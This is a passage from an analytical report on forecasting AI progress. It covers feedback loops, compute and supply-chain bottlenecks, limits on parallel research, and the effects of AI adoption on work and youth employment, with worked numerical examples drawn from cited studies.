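So far we have assumed that compute is fixed. In the economic loop, a more capable model earns more revenue, which the developer spends on compute and data to train a more capable model. This can happen without any improvement in algorithms. If the new compute also goes to experiments and AI researchers, it speeds up algorithmic progress as well.

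Cunningham and colleagues assume that spending on compute and data rises in proportion to revenue. Their condition then has three terms, which must add up to more than one. For illustration, we can leave out data and suppose that each index point raises a company's revenue by 3% and that compute accounts for 60% of its research effort.

- The core loop contributes 0.56, as before.
- Training compute contributes 6.5 × 0.03 ≈ 0.195.
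- Compute for research contributes 0.195 × 0.6 ≈ 0.117.

The total is about 0.87, so growth would still slow down without outside input. If each point raised revenue by 5%, the last two terms would be 0.325 and 0.195, and the total would be about 1.08. The company would then cross the threshold even though its core loop was no stronger.

Which figure is realistic depends heavily on the boundary. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with Anthropic a notable exception. If the best index score rises by 14 points a year, that is 8% growth per point (3^(1/14) ≈ 1.08). The 4 to 5 times a year given by 80,000 Hours would make it 10–12%. But all these percentages are based on the assumption that capability caused all the growth, including revenue from customers won from rivals and from people who were slow to adopt existing models.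 And if every company spends its extra revenue on chips, chips become more expensive.

The link is tiny so far for the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8% over three years. If the index keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will rise 42 points in that time. That works out to 0.8/42 ≈ 0.02% of output per point, which adds almost nothing to the total. Cunningham and colleagues have yet to calibrate this version of the model, and they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the core loop.

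### How two weak loops can accelerate together

Adding up the paths works when only one stock accumulates. With several stocks, each can speed up the growth of the others, and the test has to cover them all at once. Suppose there are two, software efficiency and compute, with these made-up elasticities:

| | Effect of 1% more software efficiency | Effect of 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|
| On yearly software improvement | +0.7% | +0.4% |
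| On compute added per year | +0.4% | +0.7% |

If efficiency rises by 1% and compute stays the same, yearly software improvement rises by only 0.7%, so software growth slows. Compute growth also slows if only compute rises. But if both rise by 1%, yearly software improvement and yearly additions to compute each rise by 0.7% + 0.4% = 1.1%. This is more than the 1% rise in efficiency and compute, so growth in both accelerates.

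The 1.1 is the *dominant eigenvalue* of the table. In a system like this, one mixture of increases in the stocks raises all the flows in the same proportions. Here the mixture is equal parts software and compute, but with other numbers it could be unequal. The dominant eigenvalue is the percentage by which the flows rise for a 1% rise in that mixture. Growth can sustain its own acceleration if the eigenvalue is greater than 1.

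There is a shortcut for two stocks when neither accelerates alone. The pair accelerates if the product of the two cross-links is larger than the product of the amounts by which each stock's own loop falls short of one. Each loop above falls short by 0.3, which gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the cross-links give 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the pair accelerates. If the cross-links were 0.2 each, their product would be 0.04 and growth would slow. If one cross-link were zero, the strength of the other would make no difference, because no effect would feed back to the stock where it started.

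Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* makes the same argument about three loops, in software, chip technology and chip production. It concludes that AI progress overall is more likely to accelerate than any one loop is on its own.

In a smaller example from OpenAI's July case, GPT-5.6 Sol made models 20% cheaper to run, which could also have made AI researchers cheaper to run. If inference makes up a tenth of research spending, getting 1.25 times as much of it for the same money multiplies research effort by 1.25^0.1 ≈ 1.02, an increase of about 2%. Cunningham and colleagues show that this inference loop could push the system over the threshold when the core loop alone falls short, but they think it is weak at present. They cite a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements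 early but made little progress after a few thousand dollars' worth of attempts, while spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer.

### The simulated singularity within six years

The eigenvalue test comes from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which models a whole economy with several research sectors. Discoveries become harder to make over time, so without automation, growth fades unless research inputs keep growing. But each sector's discoveries also help the others.

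Automation strengthens the feedback in two ways. Better technology can do more of the research that improves technology, and funders can get more research by buying chips to run AI, whereas before they had to hire from a limited supply of people. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the economists' column in World Commerce Review, expresses the condition in dollars. Growth becomes explosive when each dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

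In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, the economy reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that the equations give infinite output. The simulation assumes that AI has fully automated software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Full automation of software research is a very large assumption, since people still choose the direction of research at Anthropic. The model does not predict when that automation will happen, so the result is not a forecast of a singularity by 2032. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent the singularity as long as automation spreads to further tasks fast enough.

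It may seem odd that automating as little as 5% of other work could matter. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional test for fully automated research, which helps to explain it. Once AI does all the research, better algorithms let the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers. The loop then explodes if the quality of algorithms has historically grown faster than research inputs. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, both triple every year, which puts full automation exactly on the line. A small contribution from any other loop is enough to cross it. (Epoch AI goes on to question the conventional test, because researchers working in parallel may not be worth their full number.)

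A system this close to the threshold is very sensitive to its inputs. In the one-stock example at the start of this section, efficiency becomes infinite after 1/((E − 1) × ln 3) years, where E is the total elasticity. That is about 6 years if E is 1.15 and about 18 if E is 1.05. If E is 1 or less, it never happens. Existing estimates of the return to research are far too imprecise to distinguish between these values.

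This also explains how Davidson and colleagues' result can be consistent with the 9% estimate. The 9% estimate is for research in which AI mostly assisted people, while the six-year figure is for a world where AI has replaced them in software research. As AI takes over more of the work, effort should respond more strongly to capability, moving towards the second case.

### Losses and delays in development

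A good idea from an AI researcher does nothing for the next model until someone has tested it, built it in and trained on it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this process to the loop. The model has a *reproduction number*, like that of an epidemic:

R = (potential gain × share that survives) / (rate at which research gets harder)

The potential gain is how much an increase in capability would raise the productivity of later research if none of the effect were lost along the way. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R is above one, and its effect dies away if R is below one.

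Suppose the potential gain is 3 and research gets harder at a rate of 2. With no losses, R would be 1.5. If only half of the gain survives, because some results fail evaluation or never make it into the next model, R is 0.75 and the loop is below the threshold. If four fifths survives, R is 1.2 and the loop is above it. Keeping people in the process need not lower the share that survives if they review and integrate AI's work efficiently.

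The 9% estimate should probably be lowered to account for such losses, since it is based on what workers say they produce and not on what ends up in a model. If 70% of that output ended up in a model, the estimate would fall to about 6%.

Delay limits how fast the amplification can go, but doesn't affect whether R exceeds one. An initial advantage can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle, however many researchers and chips a company has. If R is 1.5, the limit is 1.5² = 2.25 times a year with a six-month cycle and 1.5 times a year with a one-year cycle. When R is just above one, the amplification is so slow at first that it is hard to distinguish from ordinary progress.

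Burtsev simulates several values of the potential gain, with a delay of six months. Half of the potential gain survives at the start, and that share rises as models improve. Capability runs from 0 today to a limit of 1, with artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. In the first row, which has no feedback, Burtsev sets the pace so that AGI arrives in 2050, in line with expert surveys.

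| Potential gain | Highest possible R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The dates have no value as forecasts, because nobody has measured the potential gain or the rate at which research gets harder, and Burtsev chose both to produce contrasting cases. The pattern is more useful. In the second row, R never comes near one, but feedback still shortens the second interval by 19 years. In the third, R exceeds one only slightly and falls back below it well before AGI as research gets harder, but the lead gained in the meantime remains.

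Burtsev also applies the eigenvalue test to companies instead of variables. The 0.7s in the two-stock table above could be the reproduction numbers of two AI companies, and the 0.4s the help each gets from the other's published research, shared software and departing staff. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but the two together could. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three companies that share a great deal with each other put 20% less effort into research than three secretive ones, but go from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years instead of 6.1. Even an accurate measurement that put Anthropic below the threshold would therefore not show whether the whole industry is below it.

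## Finding the inputs that hold the system back

The strength of a loop can change as it runs, because some of its inputs grow faster than others. If AI gives a laboratory 100 times as much research labour while its stock of chips stays the same, a shortage of chips may limit what the extra labour can achieve, making compute a *bottleneck*. The bottleneck is tighter if labour and compute are complements, which researchers need together, than if they are substitutes, which can replace one another.

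### Complements and substitutes in one formula

Economists often describe this with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. For research that uses labour L and experimental compute K, it is

output = [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where a is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a). Kwa's formula for coding is a close relative, but it lets researchers move their hours from one activity to another. A laboratory can't turn researchers into chips, so here the amounts are given.

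Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weights. Labour then rises to 100 and compute stays at 1.

- If σ = 0.5, the inner exponent is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 2.
- If σ = 1, output is 100^0.5 = 10.
- If σ = 2, the inner exponent is 0.5 and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² ≈ 30.

The same method gives the output for other increases in labour:

| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
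|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

In the top row, after labour has risen 100-fold, doubling it again would add only 0.5% to output, while doubling compute would almost double output. The elasticity of output with respect to labour has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.01, so any loop that runs through research labour has weakened in proportion.

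The result also depends on how much weight each input gets. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute makes up about two thirds of a leading laboratory's research spending. That gives labour a weight of about one third, so with σ = 1, 100 times the labour yields 100^(1/3) ≈ 4.6 times the research. Greenblatt's rule gives labour a weight of 0.55, so the same increase yields 12.6 times the research.

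### Estimates for AI research

The most direct attempt to measure σ uses the choices AI companies have made. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a cost-minimizing company should buy 2^σ times as much compute per employee, which is 1.4 times if σ = 0.5 and 4 times if σ = 2. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for this response in 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

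They then tried a second version. Testing an idea for a larger model may take a larger experiment, so they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. Compute has become cheaper, but experiments of that size have become more expensive. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean the inputs are used in fixed proportions.

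The 95% ranges, which allow for doubts about the data, are roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for the first version and −0.9 to 0.7 for the second. The ranges don't overlap, so the answer depends on whether the scarce input is compute or large experiments.

The data aren't enough to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they accept that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Even the OpenAI figure is in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the company's research and development compute that year, nine times as much as the final training runs.

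In most estimates from the rest of the economy, labour and capital are complements. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) converts these estimates into speed limits for AI research, assuming equal weights on the inputs and fixed compute. The limits range from about 2 to 100 times the current pace, and the commonly cited estimate for US manufacturing, σ = 0.7, implies a limit of about 6 times.

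Forethought finds any limit below 10 implausible. An unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small ones, while workers in a washing-machine factory have few comparable options. Its best guess for σ is between 0.83 and 1. In that range, the bottleneck has little effect at first. Ten times the labour gives 2.8 times the output if σ is 0.83 and 3.2 times if σ is 1, but a million times the labour gives 24 times the output and 1,000 times, respectively.

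The objection to using factory data is strong, because those data typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two. Over that range, every row of the table gives much the same result. But the guess of 0.83 to 1 rests on judgements about what unlimited researchers could do, which nobody has observed either.

Compute may not be the tightest limit on today's AI agents. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), agents repeated eight research projects on much faster chips, with three attempts at each. Their average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the paper concludes that poor experimental design was holding them back. The sample is small, and the bottleneck can change as agents improve, since better agents might make good use of the faster chips.

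Experiments could narrow the range for σ. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and testing how often improvements found in small training runs survive in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary labour, using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

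That survey would probably not narrow down σ much. According to the table, doubling labour raises output by between 33% and 46% for any σ from 0.5 to 2, and nobody can judge so small a difference by feel. A tenfold increase in labour separates the cases much better, since it multiplies output by 1.8 when σ is 0.5 and by 4.3 when σ is 2. AI agents make such an increase affordable to try.

### Algorithms that need larger training runs

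Compute can also limit progress after researchers have found a better algorithm, if the algorithm pays off only in large training runs.

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models of up to 29 million parameters and removed improvements one at a time. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for other improvements brought the total to less than 100-fold.

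Most of the rest seems to depend on scale. The largest single advance was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to the training runs of 2023 and credit the switch to early Transformers with a 352-fold gain. They attribute a further factor of 3.7 to a better way of dividing compute between model size and data, and 2.6 to everything else, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The first two gains, which depend on scale, make up about 88% of the logarithm of the total (ln(352 × 3.7)/ln 3,360).

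The study extrapolates a long way from very small models. Even if the measured difference in scaling is off by a quarter, the two scale-dependent gains still account for most of the total, but the exact multipliers are fragile. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Raising A alone to 100 leaves capability at 100, because the laboratory lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. If T then increases to 100 as well, capability rises to 10,000. AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips could therefore develop many good algorithms but make very little progress.

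One of the three factors in the test for self-sustaining acceleration is the return to research, which was estimated from years when training compute was growing four- or fivefold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that the return would be lower if compute grew slowly, because some of the progress attributed to research also required more compute.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reading of the same history, in which researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because compute was growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms suited to the compute they had. No one knows how many such algorithms exist.

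Scale also makes algorithmic efficiency harder to measure. Suppose a company trains the same modern design every year with more compute. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, according to Gundlach and colleagues, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A forecast that includes algorithmic efficiency should therefore state both the baseline and the size of the training run.

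### Work that researchers cannot do side by side

More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but they don't make each experiment finish sooner. If a project needs six month-long experiments in a row, each designed from the results of the last, it will take six months whether the laboratory has ten AI agents or ten million.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers it implausible that adding enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. However many engineers join a robot factory, they will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. Standard growth models allow for some duplicated effort but leave out this limit on speed.

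Coordination is a separate limit, because a million agents help only if they pursue different ideas and learn from one another's results. Copies of one model tend to share the same biases, and Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But agents can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so replacing people with AI could bring a large, one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together.

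In Trammell's model, research is limited either by the supply of researchers and chips or by the technology for dividing up their work and recombining it, whichever is scarcer. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents is an example of that technology. If the technology improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual predictions hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

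Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same task, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and the same amount of time, then recording the group size at which extra agents begin to duplicate one another's work. The time has to be fixed because a longer project also runs into harder ideas, and the resulting slowdown would look like poor coordination.

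### Growth spurts

AI may speed up one part of model development and leave another untouched. Progress then accelerates for a while and stalls, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

They give an example where two necessary processes each use compute, so that

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A is overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose the first process uses 20 units of compute and the second uses 80. AI makes the second process three times as efficient every year but does nothing for the first.

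| Year | First process | Second process | Total compute | Gain in overall efficiency that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 20 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 2.14 times |
| 2 | 20 | 8.9 | 28.9 | 1.62 times |
| 3 | 20 | 3.0 | 23.0 | 1.26 times |
| 4 | 20 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 1.09 times |

AI is as good at improving the second process in year 4 as it was in year 1, but by then the first process uses 95% of the compute. Overall efficiency can never rise more than fivefold unless somebody improves the first process too.

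Human work can limit the system in the same way as the unimproved process. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. Better technology speeds up the automated tasks by getting more AI research from each unit of compute, and it also reduces the share of tasks that need people. Only the second effect raises the limit. In the example above, cutting the unimproved part from 20 units to 10 would raise the limit from fivefold to tenfold.

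A spurt can also end because a component approaches its own limit. If the kernels that OpenAI's Sol rewrote had been using half of the chips' theoretical capacity, rewriting them could at most have doubled their speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with inference software than with new model designs, because AI does best at work that is easy to check.

The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic could be the start of such a spurt. It would be easier to tell with data on which parts of the training process AI is improving and what share of the total cost each part represents.

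### The physical supply chain

The compute that research depends on comes from a supply chain whose stages are close to perfect complements. A processor without memory or a data centre without electricity does no useful work. If chip production could support twice as much new compute next year, packaging 1.8 times as much and power 1.4 times, companies could switch on only 1.4 times as much. Goods pile up just before the bottleneck and capacity stands idle after it. Warehouses full of finished chips therefore suggest a shortage of power, and a shortage of chips is likely when data centres have power but nothing to run.

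**Chips.** TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and others, plans to invest 60 to 64 billion dollars in 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). It has nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to a report on its October earnings call (Zhang 张, *台积电法说会*, 2026). One newly announced factory should start volume production in the first half of 2028, so a forecast for 2027 can't include its output.

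Scarcity raises chip prices only moderately. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (2026) describes possible price rises of 5–10% for advanced wafers in 2027, with cost increases of up to 25% for some customers who want more than their allocation. TSMC allocates capacity instead of simply selling it to the highest bidder, so the main effect of scarcity on most buyers is delay.

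TSMC's CoWoS packaging process joins processors and memory in a single unit. Its capacity was still "extremely tight" in July 2026 (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). The 20% price rise that TSMC was reportedly considering in October would do little to reduce demand. If packaging made up a tenth of a chip's price, for instance, the rise would add only 2% to that price.

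The shortage at TSMC is shifting demand to other chip makers, assemblers and testing firms, according to Chen's *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) reports that Intel's rival process could reach the equivalent of 40,000 to 45,000 wafers a month in 2028.

Forecasts of TSMC's own capacity differ a good deal. Tom's Hardware gives 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027, a 2.1-fold increase in one year. TecnoAndroid gives 130,000 at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028, an increase of about 1.4-fold a year.

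For the world's AI computing capacity to keep growing 3.3-fold a year, yearly additions must grow as fast. Suppose all AI chips used this process. If the number of packaged wafers grew 2.1-fold a year, as on the faster path, each wafer would have to provide about 1.6 times as much computing power as a year earlier (3.3/2.1). On the slower path, with 1.4-fold growth, each would have to provide about 2.4 times as much (3.3/1.4), which would be very hard to sustain.

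**Memory.** Each Nvidia Blackwell processor has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and its successors will need more. Memory makers can shift some production away from phones and personal computers, so a shortage raises prices for all buyers and leads manufacturers to change which markets they serve. In December 2025, for example, Micron announced that it would leave the consumer memory business to serve faster-growing markets such as AI data centres. Increasing total supply requires new factories, which take years to build.

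**Power equipment.** Data centres need large transformers, and few factories make them. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a power transformer at about two and a half years in 2025. Buyers pay more, but higher prices mostly determine who gets the next available transformer, so the shortage mainly causes delays.

**Grid connections.** New lines and substations can take longer to build than the data centre itself. Dominion Energy, the utility that serves much of Northern Virginia, warned in 2024 that the largest new data centres there might wait up to seven years for a connection. Utilities generally don't auction places in the queue, so when connections are scarce, developers wait, move to regions with spare capacity, or build power plants on site.

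**Local consent.** Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth 85 billion dollars over three years, according to figures from *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The three-year total is less than 40% of what Amazon alone planned to spend in 2026 (220 billion dollars, according to Tunguz). Some cancelled projects probably move elsewhere, so the totals overstate the compute lost. But developers can't count on getting consent within a set time, and refusals could spread from one county to the next.

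### When scarcity brings its own relief

When an input is scarce, high prices and long queues attract investment, and buyers look for ways to manage with less. Both responses tend to ease the shortage, so a forecaster who assumes that a bottleneck will last is leaving out a balancing loop.

Packaging is a good test because TSMC's response is on record. By July 2026, the company expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated. Suppliers were taking up to eight months to deliver, up from three to six. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC placed its orders at existing prices instead of bargaining for discounts as it usually does. In October, GlobalFoundries agreed to make interposers, the silicon layers that connect the parts of a package, under a five-year, $2 billion contract.

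TSMC would have expanded anyway in a growing market, and a wish for more production in the United States may explain why it chose an American supplier. The upward revision and the abandoned bargaining are better evidence that scarcity mattered, because a company following its old plan would have had no reason for either. A comparison with equipment orders for TSMC products that were not in short supply would be more convincing still. If those orders rose just as much, the cause was probably general optimism. It would also help to know whether Intel's new packaging customers had first tried and failed to get capacity from TSMC.

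Efficiency work by developers short of chips is a more famous example, but its cause is harder to establish. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* examines how the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute. US export controls had limited DeepSeek's access to chips, giving it a strong reason to economize. But if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, any developer working four months later needs only 3^(−4/12) ≈ 0.69 times as much compute to get the same result. To credit scarcity, one would need to show that DeepSeek's savings exceeded that trend, were concentrated on whatever it lacked most, and were larger than those at companies with plenty of chips.

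Substitution also becomes easier with time. Forethought points out that long-run estimates of σ tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because producers invent methods that suit the inputs they have. A manufacturer might need years to reorganize around a scarce input. AI researchers might reorganize their work around scarce compute in days or weeks, but they can't pour concrete or install electrical transformers that quickly.

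A temporary bottleneck can still change a forecast substantially. GlobalFoundries doesn't expect to increase production of the interposers until the first half of 2028, about a year and a half after signing the contract. If a shortage slowed the growth of compute from 3.3 times a year to 2 times a year for that long, the stock of compute would end up smaller by a factor of (3.3/2)^1.5 ≈ 2.1. Once there is enough packaging, the extra chips will need transformers and grid connections, which take longer to add than packaging does.

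## Tracing effects on work, and from work back to AI

In the long run, customers who use AI to get work done have to pay for the chips and power. A better model affects jobs through a chain of at least five links. A capable model makes a reliable product possible, organisations adopt the product, adoption changes which tasks people do, the new mix of tasks changes how much labour employers want, and labour demand changes employment and wages. Each link has its own delay, and any one can fail on its own.

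### From a capable model to daily use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on the delays. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, divides the path from capability to social impact into four stages: developing methods, building products, early adoption by users, and adaptation by organisations and the law. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen, so they expect the effects to arrive slowly even if models improve quickly.

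The first delay comes from the difference between capability and reliability. Narayanan treats them as separate things to measure in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank. Suppose a company processes 1,000 invoices a day by hand at 5 minutes each, which takes 5,000 minutes. A model gets 95% of them right, but nobody knows which ones are wrong, so a clerk spends 2 minutes checking each invoice and 5 minutes redoing each of the 50 bad ones. That takes 2,000 + 250 = 2,250 minutes. If the model were right 99.9% of the time, the company might accept one error a day and check only one invoice in 20, which takes 100 minutes. The first model saves 55% of the labour and the second saves 98%, although their accuracy differs by only about 5 points.

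A good model can also go unused until someone builds a convenient product around it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that hardly anyone was using reasoning models nearly a year after their release. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began switching to reasoning automatically.

Adaptation takes longest. Their standard example, which O'Reilly also covers, is the electrification of factories. Early attempts brought little advantage because owners put electric power into buildings designed around one big steam engine. The large gains came only after they reorganised the factory. Some institutions never reorganise. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

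Adoption data from 2026 only partly fit this account. The Banque de France, the French central bank, surveyed about 7,000 firms between late February and early April. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67% of firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI, which is fast uptake less than three and a half years after the launch of ChatGPT. But most were experimenting or making limited use of it, and only 31% of users had seen productivity gains, or about 21% of all firms that size (0.67 × 0.31). The main obstacle to wider use, according to 38% of firms, was a lack of use cases. France may also be behind its neighbours, since Banque de France's *An AI Adoption Gap Among French Firms?* (2026) finds lower adoption among French firms than among comparable euro-area firms.

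The same survey gives some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that better technology won't overcome the barriers to diffusion. Predictive AI, the older kind that forecasts sales or detects faults, had reached only about a third of the firms. Genre and Parpais say generative AI spread more widely because it is easier to start using, since it works on ordinary text and needs little technical skill. So new capabilities did lower one barrier, though evidently not the barrier to reorganising work, which is why forecasters have reason to track intensive use. In a related French study, described below, nearly 600 of about 6,000 firms reported intensive use in early 2026.

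### Tasks and jobs

An occupation is *exposed* to AI if AI could do or assist with many of its tasks. A task is *automated* once AI does it in place of a person. A job disappears only if the employer then decides to employ fewer people. Headlines often present exposure as job loss. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), reports that estimates of the share of jobs exposed to AI range from 5% to 60%, and stresses that exposed jobs won't necessarily disappear.

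An accounts clerk might spend 16 hours a week entering data, 14 answering queries and 10 closing the books. AI could help with all three, so the job is fully exposed. If the employer automates only the data entry, 40% of the clerk's hours are freed. A firm with ten such clerks could manage with six, or keep all ten and chase more unpaid bills. A firm with one clerk still needs that clerk for the other 24 hours of work, and will probably find them something else to do with the rest.

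### When saving labour creates jobs

Total employment can rise even when each unit of output needs less labour, because lower costs can lead to lower prices and more sales. Suppose a translation agency handles 1,000 documents a year and charges $500 for each, which just covers its costs. Each document takes 10 hours of labour at $30 an hour, plus $200 of other costs. AI reduces the labour to 7 hours and costs almost nothing. The cost per document falls to 7 × 30 + 200 = $410, and the agency passes the whole saving on to its customers.

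What happens to employment depends on the price elasticity of demand:

| Elasticity | Documents sold | Hours of labour (10,000 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 × (500/410)^0.5 ≈ 1,104 | 7,730 |
| 1.0 | 1,220 | 8,540 |
| 1.8 | 1,429 | 10,000 |
| 2.5 | 1,642 | 11,500 |

Employment rises only if the elasticity is above about 1.8. The break-even value would be 1 if labour were the agency's only cost, because the price would then fall by the full 30%. When labour is a smaller share of the cost, the price falls less, so extra sales are less likely to make up for the saved hours.

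Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, compared French firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 with firms that didn't. Employment and sales rose after adoption, and employment grew even in occupations that earlier research had classed as replaceable by AI. However, the adoption data predate ChatGPT, and an adopting firm may grow by taking customers from its rivals, whose job losses would not appear in its own figures.

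The mechanism also depends on the price falling. If the agency kept charging $500, it would sell the same 1,000 documents, use 7,000 hours of labour and keep the savings as profit. French firms seem to expect something closer to this. Genre and Parpais report that, over the next three years, the firms expect larger productivity gains, no significant fall in their selling prices and a moderately negative effect on employment.

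### Young workers in three countries

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, using ratings made with GPT-4, and compared employment in the two most exposed groups with the other three.

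The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose about 6% after November 2022, and about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception.

Researchers in France and Canada have asked a similar question with different data. The Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris linked administrative records of people starting and leaving jobs to a survey of firms' AI use, according to ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026*. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that Statistics Canada used its labour force surveys.

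| | United States | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 22–25 | 21–29 | 15–29 |
| What it counts | People employed | New permanent contracts | Hiring rate |
| Period | November 2022 to June 2026 | November 2022 to March 2026 | Six months before November 2022 to six months before August 2026 |
| More exposed jobs | −11% | −28.3% | 3.2% to 3.0% |
| Less exposed jobs | +10% | −7.5% | 4.0% to 3.3% |
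| More exposed, relative to less exposed | 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81, or 19% lower | 0.717/0.925 ≈ 0.78, or 22% lower | 0.94/0.83 ≈ 1.14, or 14% higher |

The less exposed jobs are the *comparison group*. They stand in for what would have happened to the exposed jobs without AI, so the last row measures AI's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Clubic's *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes* claims in its headline that AI has destroyed 75,000 permanent contracts a year in France. If that number is the whole 28.3% fall in the exposed jobs, the 20.8 points beyond the comparison group's 7.5% fall account for 75,000 × 20.8/28.3 ≈ 55,000 contracts a year. Causes other than AI may explain some of those 55,000 too.

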